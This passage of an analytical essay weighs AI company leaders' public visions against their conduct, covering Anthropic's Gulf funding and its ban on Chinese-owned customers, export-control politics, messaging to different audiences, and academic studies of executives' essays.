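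OpenAI promised to distribute AI widely in 2015, seven years before it released ChatGPT, so that idea cannot have originated in its consumer business. Its views on which governments should have AI have been more flexible, as its partnership with the United Arab Emirates showed. The Emirates could offer money and energy. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes how MGX, an Emirati investment fund, had already joined OpenAI in January 2025 in announcing Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest outside the United States.

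Amodei has been more consistent about chip export controls. In early 2025 he said he had supported them for several years and considered them the most important policy for American national security (Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He kept arguing for them after Washington loosened them, and as Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion the following May. The controls have benefited Anthropic throughout, so what looks like conviction could also be self-interest.

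Amodei did change his position on money from the Gulf. Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi investment, according to The American Bazaar. In July 2025 he told staff, in a message *WIRED* obtained, that the company would seek money from the Emirates and Qatar. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) quotes him conceding that this would benefit "dictators" and give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic. He went ahead because of the "very large benefit" of having the capital. Qatar's state fund joined a $13 billion funding round in 2025, EnterpriseAM reported. MGX then helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026 and took part in a $65 billion round in May.

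Amodei did not change his vision to suit these investors. Six months after the message, he still listed undemocratic countries with large data centres as a threat. He can also argue that owning shares is different from having chips. In his talk at the Council, he had warned against building data centres in countries with "divided loyalties", which might seize them and side with China. Owning part of Anthropic does not allow Abu Dhabi to seize a data centre in Texas, and its stake is probably small, according to The Intercept.

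But the investment is hard to reconcile with his plan to attach political conditions to the benefits of AI. Abu Dhabi's rulers are getting a share of those benefits by investing, without having to change how they treat their critics.

### What the companies gave up

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was to turn away Chinese-owned customers. American AI companies, including OpenAI, already kept their products out of China, but Chinese companies could use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation more than 50% owned by companies based in places such as China, wherever it operated. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described this as the first such limit by an American AI company. The Decoder reported that it could affect customers including ByteDance,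 Tencent and Alibaba.

Amodei later said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. If the loss was $300 million, it was about 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the February 2026 rate. It was a larger share when the ban began, because the company was much smaller. A company that cared only about this year's sales probably would not have given up that revenue.

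A company thinking further ahead might have commercial reasons to ban Chinese-owned customers. Anthropic's announcement said that these customers could use Claude to build competing models through distillation and then "compete globally" with American companies. The ban therefore protected Anthropic's future business as well as American security. It is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than a speech would be, but weaker evidence than a sacrifice that didn't benefit the company.

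The dispute with the Pentagon comes closer to that, because Amodei was defending limits on his own government, the part of his plan that American officials least wanted to hear. The dispute put far more than one contract at risk. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public listed its conflict with the Trump administration among the risks. The Intercept argues that the conflict was superb marketing. Both may be right, but Amodei could not have known in February how customers would react.

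He also told the Council that Anthropic had delayed its first model by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, partly to avoid starting a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". It is evidence that he is sincere about safety, but little evidence of whether he believes in a coalition of democracies. OpenAI's costly pause in September 2026 was also about safety, not the distribution of power.

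Zuckerberg can point to Muse Spark Open, a model that Meta could have kept private and sold. But Meta gives up less than a company that relies on subscriptions would, because it earns its money from advertising and had already launched a better model.

### What they tell different people

Altman has long varied his message. In 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats this account from the *New Yorker*, along with one official's conclusion that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In its public filings for that year, OpenAI still promised to share AI's benefits widely.

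The contrast was as sharp in 2025. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's March submission to the White House. OpenAI cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data, which would save it money whether or not China was a threat. Three months later, Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, which mentions no rival.

Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, has expressed an even wider range of views. In January 2025, while he still ran Scale AI, he bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Within about six weeks, he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a bid for dominance through AI would provoke sabotage. A person can want to win without seeking dominance, but a reader of the advertisement would not have guessed that Wang held the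 more cautious view.

Amodei's leaked message to staff about Gulf money used the same moral language as his essays and called the investment "a real downside". Because he was not writing for the public, this is some evidence that he means it. But he also needed to persuade his staff, many of whom joined Anthropic because of its mission, that the mission had not changed.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale gave investors something closer to an ordinary business plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic also treats recursive self-improvement as the core of its business and expects to lose to its rivals without it. A month earlier, Amodei had published his essay on slowing frontier AI development. The essay and the filing are consistent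 only if every leading company slows down at once, which is the condition Anthropic sets in the filing.

Anthropic also adapts to Washington. Ding pointed out in ChinAI that Anthropic's 2028 paper adopts part of the Trump administration's plan by calling for exports of American AI.

### Research on the race and the essays

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, made the strongest academic case that self-interest drives these visions. In a 2025 paper, he called the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance a dangerous fiction, "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a longer version of the argument. He argues that many of the people who promote the story gain from it through investments or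 looser regulation, and that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

Transformer's article draws on a follow-up paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, which traces how companies have used the story since 2017 in testimony, advertisements and lobbying. Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, while facing questions about Facebook's handling of personal data. A group that Meta funds later ran advertisements linking American AI rules to Chinese success. The article then compares the story with Chinese policy. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the country's latest five-year plan says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI.

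This is good evidence that American companies exaggerate Beijing's interest in AGI, but China may still pose a competitive threat. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and if they succeeded, the Chinese government could end up with very capable models even if it had ignored the subject. Companies are also not the only ones promoting the idea of an AI cold war. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and found that officials and policy commentators largely drive the narrative, because they see AI's military uses as a matter of national security.

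In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed two texts by each of seven AI executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei and Suleyman. He labelled enthusiastic sentences, which showed great faith in technology (for example, by treating it as the main source of progress), and sceptical ones, which questioned this faith or proposed non-technological remedies. He then weighted the labels, adjusted for length and subtracted the sceptical total from the enthusiastic one.

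In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer followed an admission of risk with something that managed or excused it, often a technical fix. Five of the seven writers scored as more enthusiastic in their later text. Altman's *Washington Post* article scored as moderately enthusiastic, and *The Intelligence Age*, published two months later, as extremely so. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect a text's purpose and readership rather than a change of mind, and two texts per person are too few to tell which. The scores also measure faith in technology, which a person can have whether they want one government or everybody to be in charge.

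Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked more closely at just two essays, *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*. He found the same four moves in both:

- The writer distances himself from hype or admits to uncertainty, and then makes enormous predictions.
- He presents AI as the next step in human history, when it also depends on choices by particular companies and investors.
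- He admits to risks without letting them change his conclusion.
- He makes companies like his own seem necessary without discussing their competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett thinks two such different rivals would be unlikely to write this way unless their position pushed them towards it. He accepts that imitation and market pressure may also play a part. A comparison group would strengthen his argument. If professors who own no AI shares write about the future in the same way, running an AI company does not explain the style.

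His findings also do not explain why Amodei wants a coalition and Altman wants wide access, since they account for what the two have in common. The record of what each company did when its money was at stake is more useful for understanding their differences.

### The charge against Anthropic

Export controls help Anthropic in at least two ways. They slow down Chinese companies whose cheap models compete with Claude, and they leave more chips for American buyers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so even a small effect on chip prices would matter. Ding argues that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books is poorly placed to complain about distillation. He also suspects that Anthropic escapes criticism because many of the people best able to criticize it work there or hope to.

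However, chip supply cannot fully explain companies' positions. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also need many chips, yet Transformer reports that a trade association representing them has opposed tighter export controls. Nvidia, which would sell more chips without these controls, opposes them too. Since there is self-interest on both sides of the debate, it cannot show which side is wrong.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that he broadly agrees with restricting chip sales to China but doubts that Anthropic wants the restrictions out of love for democracy. He suspects that AI companies talk about national security to avoid regulation. His suspicion fits OpenAI's 2025 submission better than it fits Amodei, who has asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models, including Anthropic's.

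Self-interest affects how much weight a reader should give a company's position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that chip controls make the world safer, and that Anthropic is 90% likely to support the controls if they do and 60% likely if they don't. Anthropic's support should then raise the reader's estimate only to 60%. If a chip seller were 30% likely to support the controls if they make the world safer and 3% likely if they don't, its support should raise the estimate to 91%.

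This applies only to claims that readers have to take on trust, such as how many fraudulent accounts a Chinese company used to copy Claude. Anyone can check an estimate of how many chips Huawei will make, and its reliability depends on its data, regardless of who cites it. By the same reasoning, Transformer's criticism of Anthropic is a little more persuasive because, as the article discloses, Transformer's main funder has close links with the company.

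### The futures that nobody depicts

The visions differ over who should have AI, but in all of them private companies go on building it. Amodei would tax and regulate those companies, Altman would let the public own some of their shares, and Zuckerberg would have them compete. None of them describes a good future in which governments have taken over frontier development and run it as a public service. Among the company leaders, Hassabis comes closest with his proposed international laboratory, though he has not proposed closing Google DeepMind for it. Aschenbrenner forecast a government takeover, but he no longer worked for an AI company when he did.

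None of them hopes for a world that stops at today's level of AI or keeps only narrow tools, as Tegmark recommends. Barkett says such alternatives "simply do not appear" in the 2024 essays. In January 2026, Amodei did discuss stopping and explained why he thought it would fail. Suleyman would accept narrower systems, but he expects Microsoft to build and sell them.

The frontier in these futures is also nearly always American. Nobody describes a good future in which a French or Indian company leads, or in which the United States and China stay evenly matched for decades under a working treaty. Altman and Pachocki want many countries to build AI and hold power, but they don't say what those countries would do with it or how they might overrule OpenAI. People in poor countries appear mostly as recipients of medical cures and economic growth. Barkett objects that they had no part in deciding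 what the future should look like.

Hardly any company leaders imagine their own company giving up its position. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as giving its founders a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company indefinitely. OpenAI was an exception when it promised to step aside for a like-minded project, but Altman's 2026 principles omit that promise.
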